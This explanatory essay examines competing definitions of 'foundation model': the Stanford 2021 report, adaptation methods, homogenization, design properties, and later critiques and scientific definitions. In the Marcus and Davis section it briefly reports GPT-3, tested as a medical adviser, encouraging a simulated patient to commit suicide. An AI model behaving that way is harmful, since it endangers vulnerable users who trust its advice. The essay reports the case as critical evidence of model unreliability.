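# What Makes a Model a "Foundation Model": Proposed Criteria and How They Can Be Tested

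## Pretrained models, adaptation and the kinds of definition at issue

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that its developers train once on a large and varied body of data, and that they or others then adapt to many different uses. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, is a standard example because the same model can translate, answer trivia questions or classify sentences. A large group at Stanford University coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) for models trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of downstream tasks. A downstream task is any task that someone gives the model after its general training. Researchers have disagreed ever since about what else, if anything, the term requires.

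The disagreement has practical consequences. Universities have organised research around the term, though it is unclear how much of this work would have been funded under another name. Schneider (2022), in *Foundation models in brief*, counted more than ten departments and more than 100 researchers in Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence has an Institute of Foundation Models, whose K2 Team published *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes six new language models. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Defining Foundation Models for Computational Science*, complain that a growing number of papers in their field use the label without showing the generality that would justify it, which leaves peer reviewers with no shared standard for judging the claim. Legislators have also attached duties to models of roughly this class,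 such as in the EU's AI Act, so a developer may need to know whether its model is covered.

### From one model per task to transfer learning

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights little by little so that the network makes fewer errors on a set of examples. The simplest way to build one program that sorts film reviews and another that answers questions about a text is to train two networks, each starting from random weights and using its own labelled data (examples to which people have attached the right answers).

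Transfer learning applies what a network has learned on one task to another. Image researchers were doing this for at least a decade before the Stanford report. They trained a network to name the objects in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, then continued training from the resulting weights on the images they cared about. The first, general stage is called pretraining, and its task often matters only as preparation for later ones. This method relied on labelled data, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the cost of annotation limits the benefits of such pretraining.

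Language researchers moved in the same direction in steps, as the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), describes. At first they pretrained only word vectors, lists of numbers that each represent one word, and fed these into networks designed for a single task. By 2018 they were pretraining a whole network and then training it further on the task, so they no longer needed a different design for each task. Strong results still required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for every new task.

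### GPT-3 from pretraining to use

Self-supervised learning takes its targets from the data, so pretraining no longer needs annotators. For example, a model can be trained to predict the hidden word "harbour" from the rest of the sentence "The ship left the harbour at dawn". Google's language model BERT learned this way. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage at random and trained the network to recover them from the context on both sides.

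GPT-3 uses only the preceding text to assign a probability to every possible next token. Training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next by looking for the weights that maximise the sum of log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where wₜ is the token at position t. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3's 175 billion weights on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, with some from books and Wikipedia. A model trained this way is a base model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes base models as generally not yet suited to practical applications, so someone still has to adapt them to a purpose.

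That fitting is called adaptation, and there are several ways to do it. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports results for three of them with GPT-3 on one task, MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on labelled examples of the task and lets every weight change. Fine-tuned GPT-3 reached 89.5% accuracy on MNLI. Fine-tuning BERT takes little compute. Devlin and colleagues added one output layer per task and could reproduce any of their results from the pretrained model in at most an hour on a single Google Cloud processor. But fine-tuning produces a full copy of the network for each task, and a copy of GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes.

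Training a small set of added weights avoids storing a full copy of the model for each task. Hu and colleagues froze GPT-3's weights and placed new ones beside them. Where the original network multiplies an input x by a matrix of weights W, the adapted network computes Wx + BAx, and training changes only B and A. In GPT-3, an attention matrix, which helps control how the network combines information from different tokens, has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers. B has 12,288 rows but only r columns, and A has r rows and 12,288 columns. With r = 1, which was enough on the tasks they tried, B and A together hold 24,576 numbers. With 4.7 million weights added across the whole network, the adapted model scored 91.7% on MNLI, slightly better than full fine-tuning. In a typical configuration, a hundred adapted versions need about 354 gigabytes of storage, compared with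 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

Prompting does not change the model's weights. The user writes an instruction, some worked examples or both into the input, and the model continues the text. Brown and colleagues call this in-context learning and sort it by the number of worked examples: none (zero-shot), one (one-shot), or as many as fit into the input, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). They deliberately leave open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training. With six worked examples, GPT-3 scored 40.6% on MNLI, not far above the 33% expected from random guessing. Few-shot prompting did much better on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. GPT-3 scored 71.2%, compared with 60.5% for a fine-tuned version of T5, another pretrained model, with both answering without consulting documents.

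The MNLI results show that prompting alone can underestimate a pretrained model. A tester who only prompted GPT-3 would have concluded that it was nearly useless for the task, yet the same weights reached about 90% after further training. Fine-tuning can instead lead testers to credit pretraining with too much. MNLI has some 392,000 labelled training examples, so a high score after fine-tuning does not show how much of the success is due to pretraining. Measuring that requires a comparable network that went through the same fine-tuning without being pretrained.

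Models are now trained in more stages. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* first learned to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens, some fifty times GPT-3's total. A "mid-training" stage continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more selected text. Then came reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic checker scores the outcomes, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. A final round of fine-tuning on demonstrations closed the remaining gaps. Because the mid-training data already included instruction-following text and records of AI agents at work, the line between general training and adaptation to a use is blurred, and a definition that relies on that line has to specify which stage of the model it covers.

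### Four kinds of definition

None of these techniques was new in 2021. *Foundation models for high-energy physics* (2025), a review, remarks that the Stanford definition essentially describes transfer learning, and Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the underlying methods had existed for decades. For the term to mean something narrower than "pretrained model", a definition has to add a further condition. The proposed definitions rely on different kinds of fact to do this.

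Some define a foundation model by the data and training objective its developers used. The review *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* (2025) turns the Stanford definition into a three-item checklist that includes broad training data and self-supervised learning. Anyone with access to the training records can check such facts, at least in principle, but it is not always clear which methods count as self-supervised. CLIP, an OpenAI model, learned from images and the text that accompanied them online. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) observed that different authors had called methods in this line of work unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised.

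Other definitions are based on what the model can do, regardless of its origins. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models* (McDermott, Pollet and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on models that accept any pair of an input x and a task t, from a stated space of tasks, and return a probability distribution over answers with no further training. The model need not have learned by self-supervision, and its answers need not be good. A model with terrible predictions on every task still has the required form. The physics review, by contrast, allows fine-tuning but requires the model to perform better on the downstream task when it starts from its pretrained representation than when it starts without it. Both are definitions by capability, but testing them requires quite different experiments.

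The word "foundation" describes a model's role. Bommasani and colleagues chose it for a model that is incomplete in itself but serves as the common basis for many task-specific models, and they rejected "general-purpose model" because it does not convey that incompleteness. A model's role depends on what other people do with it, so two identical copies of a network would have different roles if a whole field built on one and nobody used the other. By the Stanford group's account, self-supervised language modelling was one subfield of language research before 2019 and the basis of most of it afterwards, once using BERT had become the norm. Establishing that a model has this kind of role requires studying its users, because benchmark scores do not measure how widely others build on it.

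The last option is to define a foundation model by the size of its training run, usually measured as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training GPT-3 took on the order of 10²³ FLOP. Some proposals instead count parameters, which measure the size of the model. Regulators have reason to favor such figures because a developer can estimate them before training starts, but the figures may or may not reflect anything important about the finished model.

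### Conditions and typical traits

A definition must also specify how each condition affects whether something counts as a foundation model. A condition is necessary if every foundation model meets it, and sufficient if everything that meets it is a foundation model. Learning from data is necessary but not sufficient, since spam filters also learn from data and are not foundation models. Choi and colleagues use this condition to exclude the finite element method, a general technique for solving the equations of physics that engineers reuse across many problems but that does not learn from data.

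A strict definition consists of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient, so one clear counterexample refutes it. A list of typical traits can still be accurate if some members of the class lack some of the traits. Schneider gives such a list in a table that contrasts foundation models with earlier deep learning, including traits such as very large size, self-supervised training, unlabelled data and use through prompting. Schneider also counts BERT as an early foundation model, though people normally adapt BERT by fine-tuning. The table is therefore sound as a description of common traits, but as a strict definition it would exclude one of Schneider's own examples.

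Much of the disagreement over the term is about whether a trait is required or only typical. The Stanford definition puts "generally" before "self-supervision at scale", which makes self-supervision a typical trait. The brain-imaging review omits "generally" and lists self-supervision as a criterion, while the physics review does not require it. Choi and colleagues explicitly separate required traits from desirable ones. For example, they require wide generalisation without retraining from scratch, but class continued improvement with more data as only desirable. Even a condition that everyone accepts as necessary may be untestable as stated, because words such as "broad" and "wide" set no threshold.

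### Eight cases

The following models differ enough in origin, size and use to put pressure on any proposed criterion.

- Word vectors: one fixed list of numbers for each word, the same in every sentence.
- An ImageNet classifier: a network pretrained on about 1.28 million photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories.
- BERT: up to 340 million parameters, pretrained mainly to fill in hidden words in books and Wikipedia.
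- GPT-3: 175 billion parameters, pretrained to predict the next token.
- CLIP: pretrained to match 400 million images with their texts; Radford and colleagues tested it zero-shot on more than 30 datasets.
- Whisper: OpenAI's speech transcriber, which learned from 680,000 hours of audio with imperfect transcripts, according to the survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025).
- A weather model: a network that learns from past states of the atmosphere to forecast later ones.
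- HyenaDNA: 1.6 million parameters, pretrained to predict the next letter of a single human reference genome; Nguyen, Poli and colleagues (2023), in *HyenaDNA*, call it a genomic foundation model.

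## The 2021 Stanford definition and its lists of properties

Bommasani and colleagues define foundation models in the opening paragraph of their report and give BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP as examples in the same sentence. In the next paragraph, they sum up the significance of these models in two words, emergence and homogenization. Some seventy pages later, a section on model design proposes five properties as "essential for a foundation model". Treating all of this as one definition would exclude BERT and GPT-3, because one of the five properties is handling several kinds of data and both models handle only text.

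The definition describes a trained model, emergence and homogenization describe how AI research had changed over thirty years, and the five properties describe network designs, some of which did not exist yet. These passages differ in subject partly because more than 100 people worked on the report, with a different group writing each of its 26 sections. They state that not every author shares every view in it.

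The Stanford report's contributors did not agree on which trait defines a foundation model. Christopher Potts and coauthors, writing on language understanding, call "foundation model" an informal label without a precise technical definition, but say self-supervision is arguably its one defining characteristic. Kathleen Creel and coauthors, writing on the ethics of scale, say the defining feature is the capacity to be usefully adapted to many tasks.

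### The clauses of the definition

The definition has two wordings. In the report's abstract, Bommasani and colleagues describe models "trained on broad data at scale" that can be adapted to a wide range of downstream tasks. Two months later, Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, who led the writing, used a different wording in *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), a post for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It describes models trained on broad data "(generally using self-supervision at scale)". Schneider quotes this second wording from the report as well.

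The difference matters for small models. The first wording requires scale, while the second mentions it only in brackets, after "generally", as something developers usually use. HyenaDNA, which has 1.6 million weights, is a foundation model under the second wording if its data and uses are broad enough. Applying the first wording also requires deciding whether its training was large.

The word "generally" makes self-supervision typical but not required, so a model trained on human labels can still qualify. ImageNet classifiers are a difficult case because researchers adapted them to many other image tasks. The definition excludes them only if 1,000 categories of photographs are too narrow to count as broad data, or if the later tasks were too similar to one another. Bommasani and colleagues treat these classifiers as forerunners, but their definition does not settle whether they qualify.

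Potts and the others remove this ambiguity by requiring self-supervision, which creates worse problems. They count any model whose only training objective is to learn which symbols tend to occur together in its training data. A program that learned to predict the next letter of a single novel would therefore qualify, while the largest K2-Horizon model might not, because it was also trained with reinforcement learning. The Stanford definition's weaker wording, that foundation models "generally" use self-supervision, fits the examples better.

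The definition includes self-supervision mainly because it makes training on broad data practical. To learn broad abilities, a model needs both varied data and a training task that requires varied skills. Alex Tamkin, who wrote the report's section on training, calls this property of the task domain completeness. Predicting the next word of a document may require a model to work out what a pronoun refers to, whether a review is favourable, or how a phrase translates. Learning to label reviews as favourable or unfavourable may teach it much less, however varied the reviews are. Tamkin acknowledges that it is hard to tell in advance which training tasks have this property, or to measure the full breadth of what a model has learned.

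The definition does not specify how broad the training data must be. LegalBERT was trained only on legal documents, and the report cites evidence that it does better than BERT at classifying and tagging legal text. Its data are narrower than BERT's but broader than a collection of tenancy contracts. The definition gives no point of comparison, so two people could agree on every fact about LegalBERT and still disagree about whether it is a foundation model.

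The phrase "can be adapted" does not require that anyone has already adapted the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* does not specify who must be able to adapt it, or with what resources. Its section on adaptation lists three things that limit the choice of method: the available computing power and storage, the amount of labelled data for the task, and access to the model's gradients, which show how each weight should change. If a company offers only a model's outputs over the internet, its customers can adapt the model only by prompting, while its own engineers can retrain every weight.

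The phrase also sets no standard of success. Creel and the others write "usefully adapted", which at least rules out adaptations that fail. The one-sentence definition lacks the physics review's requirement that pretraining must have helped.

### Homogenization

Emergence, the first of the two summary words, means that behaviour arises from training without anyone explicitly building it in. Bommasani and colleagues' main example is GPT-3's in-context learning. Homogenization is the reuse of the same few methods or models across many applications, and they trace it through three periods. From the 1990s, one learning algorithm, such as logistic regression, could serve many applications, but for tasks such as object recognition, experts still had to design the input features by hand. From about 2010, deep networks learned those features themselves, so one network design could serve many applications,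 usually with separate training for each. With foundation models, applications share the trained weights. By 2021, according to the report, almost all leading language systems were adapted from one of a few models, such as BERT, RoBERTa, BART and T5.

On this account, homogenization is a matter of degree and is older than foundation models. Researchers already shared the trained weights of ImageNet networks. Foundation models increased the number of different tasks that started from the same weights.

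Schneider distinguishes between concentration of models, of the datasets they learn from and of the organisations that build them, any of which can occur without the others. Bommasani and colleagues mention that networks trained on ImageNet often learned the same shortcuts, such as recognising a cow by the green grass behind it. Teams working separately could produce networks that made the same errors because they had trained them on the same photographs.

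Researchers can measure how much development concentrates on particular models by tracing which models were built from which. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected metadata for about 2.56 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, and linked each model to the one it came from where records allowed. The resulting network has 685,139 models, of which 61,386 are base models. It covers well under half of the site, because about 1.8 million models had no usable record of descent. Most models in the network have few or no descendants, and a small minority have a great many. The largest connected group holds 43.7% of the network and includes BERT, GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B. The models in this group need not share a single ancestor, because a model that merges two parents joins their families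 into one group.

Wei and colleagues also measured how often a derived model replaces its parent as the base for further models. For the 90 days after a model's release, they counted the later models built on it but not on its parent (X), on both (Y), and on the parent but not on it (Z). Their index is (X − Z) / (X + Y + Z), apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With X = 3, Y = 1 and Z = 2, the index is 1/6, or about 0.17, a slight shift towards the newer model. The average over 29,286 models was −0.53, and the most common score was close to −1, so developers mostly kept building on the parent. This fits the idea that a few models serve as common bases for long periods, although low scores are easy to get because a popular parent attracts many derivatives whatever its offspring are like.

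Commercial products show a similar concentration. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used AI agents, products in which a model carries out tasks by taking actions such as browsing the web or running code. Nearly all of them rely on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini.

Creel and the others use "homogenization" differently, to mean the possibility that the same people will get the same treatment from many automated systems. If several banks adapt one model to assess loans, an applicant whose risk the model overestimates may be turned down by all of them. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on arbitrary decisions in machine learning, lists a separate term for this, "outcome homogenization", and notes that it can arise when systems share only some components.

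The best evidence of homogenization comes from systems that are not foundation models. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million job applications that passed through one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and for each client the vendor trained a classifier to distinguish the results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for rejection from all ten, more than chance would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions before the share rejected everywhere was sure to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

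Each of those classifiers performed a single task for one kind of job. They had much in common, including a vendor, a training method and twelve of the games, and 42 of them screened applicants for more than one company. Finding that many systems reject the same people is therefore not evidence that they are built on a foundation model.

Much of what people do with a shared model can also stay diverse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), a study of contests on the data-science site Kaggle, found that AI coding assistants appeared to standardize programming style while the general approaches to the problems stayed varied. For example, more and more programmers used the number 42 to start their random-number generators. The contests would therefore have looked much more homogenized to someone measuring style alone than to someone measuring approaches.

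*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) examines whether such uniformity does harm. It disputes the quick analogy with agriculture, where one disease can destroy a field of identical plants, and considers specific objections instead. One is that a single algorithm may shut some people out of every opportunity. Another is that it may leave people too little power to improve their prospects honestly, or make the system too easy to game. These are reasons to care about widely used models, but they would apply equally to a widely used hiring test.

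### Two models with the same weights

Suppose two companies independently produce networks with exactly the same weights. One publishes its network, and thousands of developers adapt it for their products. The other stores its network on a disk and never releases it.

The published network and its stored copy are both foundation models under the definition, because both learned from broad data and engineers with access to the files could adapt either one to the same tasks. Only the published network has caused homogenization, because thousands of products inherit its flaws and none inherit them from the stored copy.

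The two networks don't need identical weights for the example to work. Suppose they start from different random weights and finish training with different weights but the same score on every test. They are then two separate models with the same abilities, and only one is the basis of other people's work. This avoids the objection that identical weights are one model in two places, so that its adoption anywhere makes it a foundation model everywhere.

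Bommasani and colleagues sometimes write as if adoption makes a model a foundation model. They date the start of the foundation-model era to a "sociological inflection point" around the introduction of BERT, when language researchers came to accept that a single model could serve many tasks. If general acceptance were a condition, BERT would have become a foundation model after its release without any change to its weights, and it could stop being one when researchers moved on to something else.

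Bommasani and Liang's October 2021 post suggests a compromise by saying that the name emphasises the function the models "(are intended to) serve". If intention is enough, the stored network qualifies as long as its makers trained it as a base for other systems. But this test would wrongly exclude a model that its makers built for one purpose and other people later found useful for many. Intention is also hard to check from outside the company.

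The abstract contains a better solution. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the effectiveness of these models across so many tasks "incentivizes homogenization", meaning that developers have a reason to build on a model that suits many tasks. Homogenization can therefore be a usual effect of foundation models without being part of the definition. The stored network is a foundation model that has not had this effect. On this reading, a developer can test whether a model meets the definition before releasing it, but homogenization shows up only later, in records like those that Wei and colleagues collected. An agency worried about one flaw spreading through thousands of products needs those records, because testing the weights could not show which of the two networks people were using.

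### Five properties of a network design

The section on model design, by Drew Hudson and six co-authors, asks which "desirable properties" a network should have to "give rise to a foundation model". They name five:

- Expressivity: the range of functions or data distributions that a model can represent.
- Scalability: the capacity to be trained efficiently at larger size and to keep improving with more data and compute.
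- Multimodality: connecting different kinds of data, such as text, images and sound.
- Memory capacity: storing a large amount of knowledge and retrieving it when needed.
- Compositionality: the principle that a whole is understood from its parts and the rules that combine them. The authors hope it will help models cope with new situations.

The claim that these properties are essential weakens within a few pages. The section first calls them essential for a foundation model. Its summary calls them essential for "the next generation of foundation models", and its final sentence calls them "desiderata", or things to be wished for. The overview near the front of the report says that the transformer, the network design behind BERT and GPT-3, already has expressivity and scalability, and that the other three properties "may be essential" in future. Schneider similarly finds that foundation models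 differ from earlier deep learning mostly in expressivity and scalability, and less in the other properties.

So only expressivity and scalability could be conditions that the models of 2021 had to meet. Even together they would not be sufficient, because they are properties of a network's design. A transformer with GPT-3's design but random weights would have both without having learned anything from data.

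#### Multimodality

BERT and GPT-3 show that a foundation model does not have to be multimodal. Bommasani and Liang confirm this in their October post, where they describe foundation models as a strict superset of large language models, so every large language model is a foundation model, including those that have never processed an image. They also write that foundation models "can (and increasingly should)" be grounded, that is, connected to the world through images, video or other sensory data, which suggests that grounding is not a requirement.

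Hudson and colleagues in one place describe multimodality as handling content from different "sources and domains". GPT-3 meets this loose condition because it learned from news, fiction and computer code, but so does a spam filter that reads both advertisements and private letters. A strict condition would exclude too much. Hudson and colleagues remark that no model had yet gone beyond a "shallow alignment" of vision and language, so requiring anything deeper would have left no foundation models in 2021.

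CLIP is an example of shallow alignment. It has one network for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, u for the image and v for the text, and the model combines the two only at the end, by computing the dot product u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ. A high result means the text fits the picture. This is enough to pick the best caption from a list. Other designs, such as ViLBERT, combine the image and the words early, which suits questions like "What is the person on the left holding?" Hudson and colleagues leave open which arrangement is best and how many weights the different kinds of data should share.

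A tester can easily find out which kinds of input a model accepts. Testing whether the model connects them requires a task that needs both inputs, such as a question about a picture that can be answered only by looking at the picture. Passing this test is not enough to make a model a foundation model. A network that only matches chest X-rays to written reports handles two kinds of data but may be useless for any other purpose.

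Hudson and colleagues argue that multimodality could improve models because they learn language better when they can relate it to something outside language, and because words help a vision system form abstract concepts. A multimodal model could also combine all the information about a patient, such as scans and written notes. Schneider lists multimodality alongside memory and compositionality but adds that it can also be seen as part of expressivity, since a model that captures text, images and audio captures a wider range of information.

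#### Memory capacity

Memory capacity is harder to test because a network can store knowledge in two places. It can hold facts in its weights, as GPT-3 did when it answered general-knowledge questions without retrieving documents, or it can retrieve relevant passages from a separate store, such as a collection of encyclopedia articles, before answering.

If any knowledge in the weights counts as memory, every trained network meets the condition, including an ImageNet classifier that has learned what a zebra looks like. If the model must have a separate store, the condition excludes BERT and GPT-3. An intermediate version could require a large amount of stored knowledge, which a tester could estimate by asking the model thousands of factual questions without giving it any documents. Hudson and colleagues do not say how much would be enough.

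They give reasons for wanting a separate store. A developer can correct the store by changing one paragraph, whereas facts in the weights go out of date and retraining is expensive. Users can see which document an answer came from. The model can also be smaller. Schneider notes that systems which look up documents have outperformed models without retrieval that were about ten times as large. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, GPT-3 scored about 30, while more specialised systems that looked up documents scored above 40. Those systems were built on variants of foundation models such as BART, so a foundation model can supply the language skills while a separate store holds much of the knowledge.

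But Hudson and colleagues also see a drawback to more memory. A network that can look everything up has less need to compress what it reads into general patterns, and they suggest that GPT-3 may have acquired in-context learning partly because its memory was limited. If so, more memory could make a model less general, which would make memory a strange requirement for a model valued mainly for serving many tasks.

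### The name, and whether the models are incomplete

Bommasani and Liang recount that the Stanford group first considered existing names. "Large language model" was too narrow, because the group was also interested in images, proteins and other data. "Self-supervised model" singled out the training objective, and "pretrained model" suggested that everything interesting happened after pretraining. The group also considered new names, including "base model", "platform model", "inframodel", "polymodel", "pluripotent model" and "universal model". After several weeks of debate and a tournament in which the whole centre took part, it settled on "foundation model", though the name was not everyone's favourite. It avoided "foundational" because that word implied that the models supply the basic principles of AI. Critics still attacked the name, although Bommasani and Liang point out that foundations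 can be shaky and thought the existing ones were shaky in significant ways.

The term "foundation" reflects the idea that the models are incomplete. Bommasani and Liang write that a foundation is "fundamentally unfinished" and needs more building, possibly a lot, before it is useful. The report is less consistent, because its overview calls the models unfinished and says that people "generally should not" use them directly, while its section on adaptation says only that adapting a model before use is necessary for "some applications".

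The meaning of "incomplete" depends heavily on what counts as adaptation. Bommasani and colleagues include prompting, such as adding "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") to the end of an article so that the model continues with a summary. If adding those few characters counts as further building, then every use of the model involves building. Calling the model incomplete then means only that it does nothing until somebody gives it an input, which is also true of a pocket calculator.

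The claim that a foundation model is incomplete is more informative if it concerns how much the model gains from further training. GPT-3 needed fine-tuning to do well on the sentence-comparison task MNLI, so it was incomplete for that task, but prompting alone was enough for the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA. Incompleteness in this sense can be measured, but it varies by task and shrinks as developers improve their models. A model that did nearly everything well from a plain request would hardly be incomplete, but it would still meet the definition because it would have learned from broad data and be adaptable to many tasks.

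The AI assistants of 2026 are close to that description for many everyday purposes. People type a request in ordinary language and use the answer, with no engineer in between. The developer has already done much of the further building by fine-tuning the model to follow instructions before releasing it. People still use the term "foundation model" for these fine-tuned models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* refers to GPT, Claude and Gemini as foundation model families, and the versions that other companies pay to build on have normally been through the developer's fine-tuning. Reserving the term for the base model, before that fine-tuning, and calling the assistant an adapted model would preserve the 2021 claim, but it would not match this usage.

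Bommasani and colleagues did not follow such a rule either. They call Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code, a foundation model, and they note that its training could start from GPT-3. Codex was thus both an adaptation of another model and the base for a product, the programming assistant GitHub Copilot.

Agents may support the original claim less well than they seem to, because the model inside an agent is incomplete in the same way as almost any model in a commercial product. Besides the model, an agent needs software that passes the model's instructions to a web browser or another program, and usually rules about what it may do. Bommasani and colleagues made the same point about AI products in general, which combine a model with filters, custom rules and other components. The hiring classifier at pymetrics, for example, is no use without the games that supply its data.

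The only remaining part of the claim is that other people can build on the model, which "can be adapted" already covers. Stanford HAI's glossary entry, *What are Foundation Models?*, has since dropped the idea of incompleteness and does not mention self-supervision. It adds that the models typically have billions of parameters, many more than BERT. It also describes a foundation model as a "single, multipurpose base" for many applications, although the Stanford group rejected the name "multi-purpose model" in 2021.

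## Stricter and looser definitions proposed since 2021

The Stanford definition does not require that a foundation model be reliable or that pretraining make it better. Several later proposals add one of these conditions. Others drop conditions so that more models in a particular science qualify.

### Whether a foundation has to be reliable

In *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, a 2021 response to the Stanford report, cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and computer scientist Ernest Davis make the most detailed case against the name "foundation model". They start from the ordinary meaning of "foundation", which is something dependable enough that people can build more complex things on it. For example, programmers can write a word processor or a web browser because the operating system underneath stores and retrieves files with almost perfect reliability.

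From this, Marcus and Davis infer by analogy that a foundation for AI should absorb new information and use it reliably, reason reliably from one point to another, and extract the meaning of a text. They argue that the models of 2021 did none of this reliably, so calling them foundations was misleading.

Their evidence is a series of model failures. An image model mistook an apple for an iPod because the apple had a piece of paper on it with the word "iPod". Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person with a cold who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice, and in GPT-3's continuation, the person drank the mixture and died. The linguist Allyson Ettinger found that BERT completed both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird". GPT-3, when tested as a medical adviser, encouraged a simulated patient to commit suicide.

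These examples show that the models sometimes failed badly, but not how often. It is also unclear what the models were supposed to be reliable at. An operating system has a specification, so a programmer can tell a malfunction from correct behaviour. GPT-3's training only taught it to continue text in a likely way. A sudden death may be a likely continuation of a story, but it is clearly a failure if the user wanted to know whether the juice was safe.

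Marcus and Davis also list seven things they consider indispensable:

- A running record of the world, such as what is in the house where a robot works or what has happened to each character in a story.
- Knowledge that the system can reuse. From the fact that most people in Warsaw speak Polish, it should infer that someone from Warsaw probably does.
- Reasoning about how things are related, beyond identifying each of them.
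- Compositionality. Told that a woman went up a mountain and came down with a diamond, the system should infer that she now has one.
- Common sense, starting with time, space and causality.
- Reasoning about what it knows, for example that drinking a non-toxic mixture is unlikely to kill anyone.
- An ability to represent and reason about human values.

Two of these resemble compositionality and memory capacity, which are on the Stanford report's list of properties. But Marcus and Davis present most of the seven as requirements for general intelligence, which is a much higher standard than being a good base for other systems. For example, an operating system, their own example of a proper foundation, has no common sense and cannot reason about human values.

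They also quote two other sceptics, whose objections differ from theirs. Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley, told a workshop on foundation models that the models were "castles in the air". Malik (2021) explains in *Response on "Foundation Models"* that the phrase referred to their lack of grounding in perception and action. Such grounding is neither necessary for reliability (a chess program can be reliable without it) nor sufficient (a toddler has it but is unreliable). Malik did not object to pretraining, and pointed out that the Berkeley group had helped pioneer it for detecting objects in images. Malik rejected the claim that large language models are a template for all AI research, which the Stanford group may not have intended.

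Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for work on probability and causal reasoning, asked on Twitter what scientific principle would let foundation models get around the known limits of methods that rely on data. One such limit is in identifying causes. For example, records of who took a drug and who recovered do not by themselves show that the drug worked, because healthier people may have been more likely to take it. This limit applies to any method that learns only from such records, so it does not distinguish foundation models from other models.

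Bommasani and Liang replied to the critics in their October 2021 post for Stanford HAI, writing that "foundation" describes a model's function, that foundations can be shaky, and that they did not believe these models alone were the foundation of AI. They agreed with Malik about grounding and gave examples of models that already had some grounding, such as MERLOT, which learned from YouTube videos with transcribed speech. They also suggested combining foundation models with methods that impose structure from the start, such as causal networks. This could partly address Pearl's concern, because some causal assumptions would then come from outside the data.

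The reply succeeds as a point about definitions. If reliability were a condition, "unreliable foundation model" would be a contradiction, and the critics would lose the most natural way to state their complaint. But Bommasani and Liang also wanted the word to convey the seriousness of building "durable, robust, and reliable bedrock". They meant this as a goal for developers, while Marcus and Davis worried that people would take it as a description of the models, and someone who sees only the name cannot tell which is meant.

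At least one of the limits Marcus and Davis described no longer holds. They doubted that foundation models could convert 1,256 Indian rupees into Danish kroner, because the models were bad at arithmetic and had no natural way to consult a database. AI agents can now look up the exchange rate online and run code to do the multiplication.

An agent that can do such conversions may still get some wrong. A definition that required reliability would therefore have to specify the job and an acceptable error rate, and Marcus and Davis specify neither.

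### A strict definition for computational science

Computational scientists simulate physical systems, such as the air around a wing, by solving the equations that govern them. Choi and colleagues define a foundation model for this field as a data-driven model trained on a broad range of scientific applications or physical systems. It must serve as a reusable base and generalise widely across scientific problems, the shapes and meshes on which they are solved, tasks and physical conditions. It can be lightly fine-tuned, but must not need retraining from scratch or changes to its structure.

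This is stricter than the Stanford definition. A model of fluid flow could serve many downstream tasks, such as designing pipes and predicting the spread of smoke, and still fail to meet it because the model cannot handle solids. But Choi and colleagues list as an open question whether a model restricted to fluid or solid mechanics could qualify if it generalised well enough within that field.

They describe respect for physical laws, reliable extrapolation, improvement with more data and mathematical guarantees as desirable but not required. However, when they assess seven existing works, they repeatedly count missing physical laws against a model, and they end by listing scientific consistency as a requirement of their definition. They also leave open whether conservation laws should be a strict requirement. A developer whose model breaks such a law could therefore cite the paper either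 for or against calling it a foundation model.

#### How DD-FEM works

Choi and colleagues propose their own route to a foundation model, the Data-Driven Finite Element Method, or DD-FEM. The ordinary finite element method divides an object into small pieces called elements. Within each element, it approximates the unknown quantity u, such as temperature, as a sum of simple functions:

u(x) ≈ c₁φ₁(x) + c₂φ₂(x) + … + cₙφₙ(x)

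The functions φ are fixed polynomials, the same for every problem. The computer finds the numbers c that make the whole assembly satisfy the governing equation as closely as possible, with neighbouring elements fitting together.

DD-FEM learns the functions φ from data instead. Engineers first simulate many small pieces of the kind of system they want to model, then compress the results into a few patterns that can reproduce most of them. Because these patterns suit the problem better than general-purpose polynomials, the elements can be much larger and the computer has fewer numbers to find. Some versions replace the sum with a neural network that turns a short list of numbers into a solution for the element. Either way, the computer still solves the governing equation over the assembled object, so the user has to know that equation.

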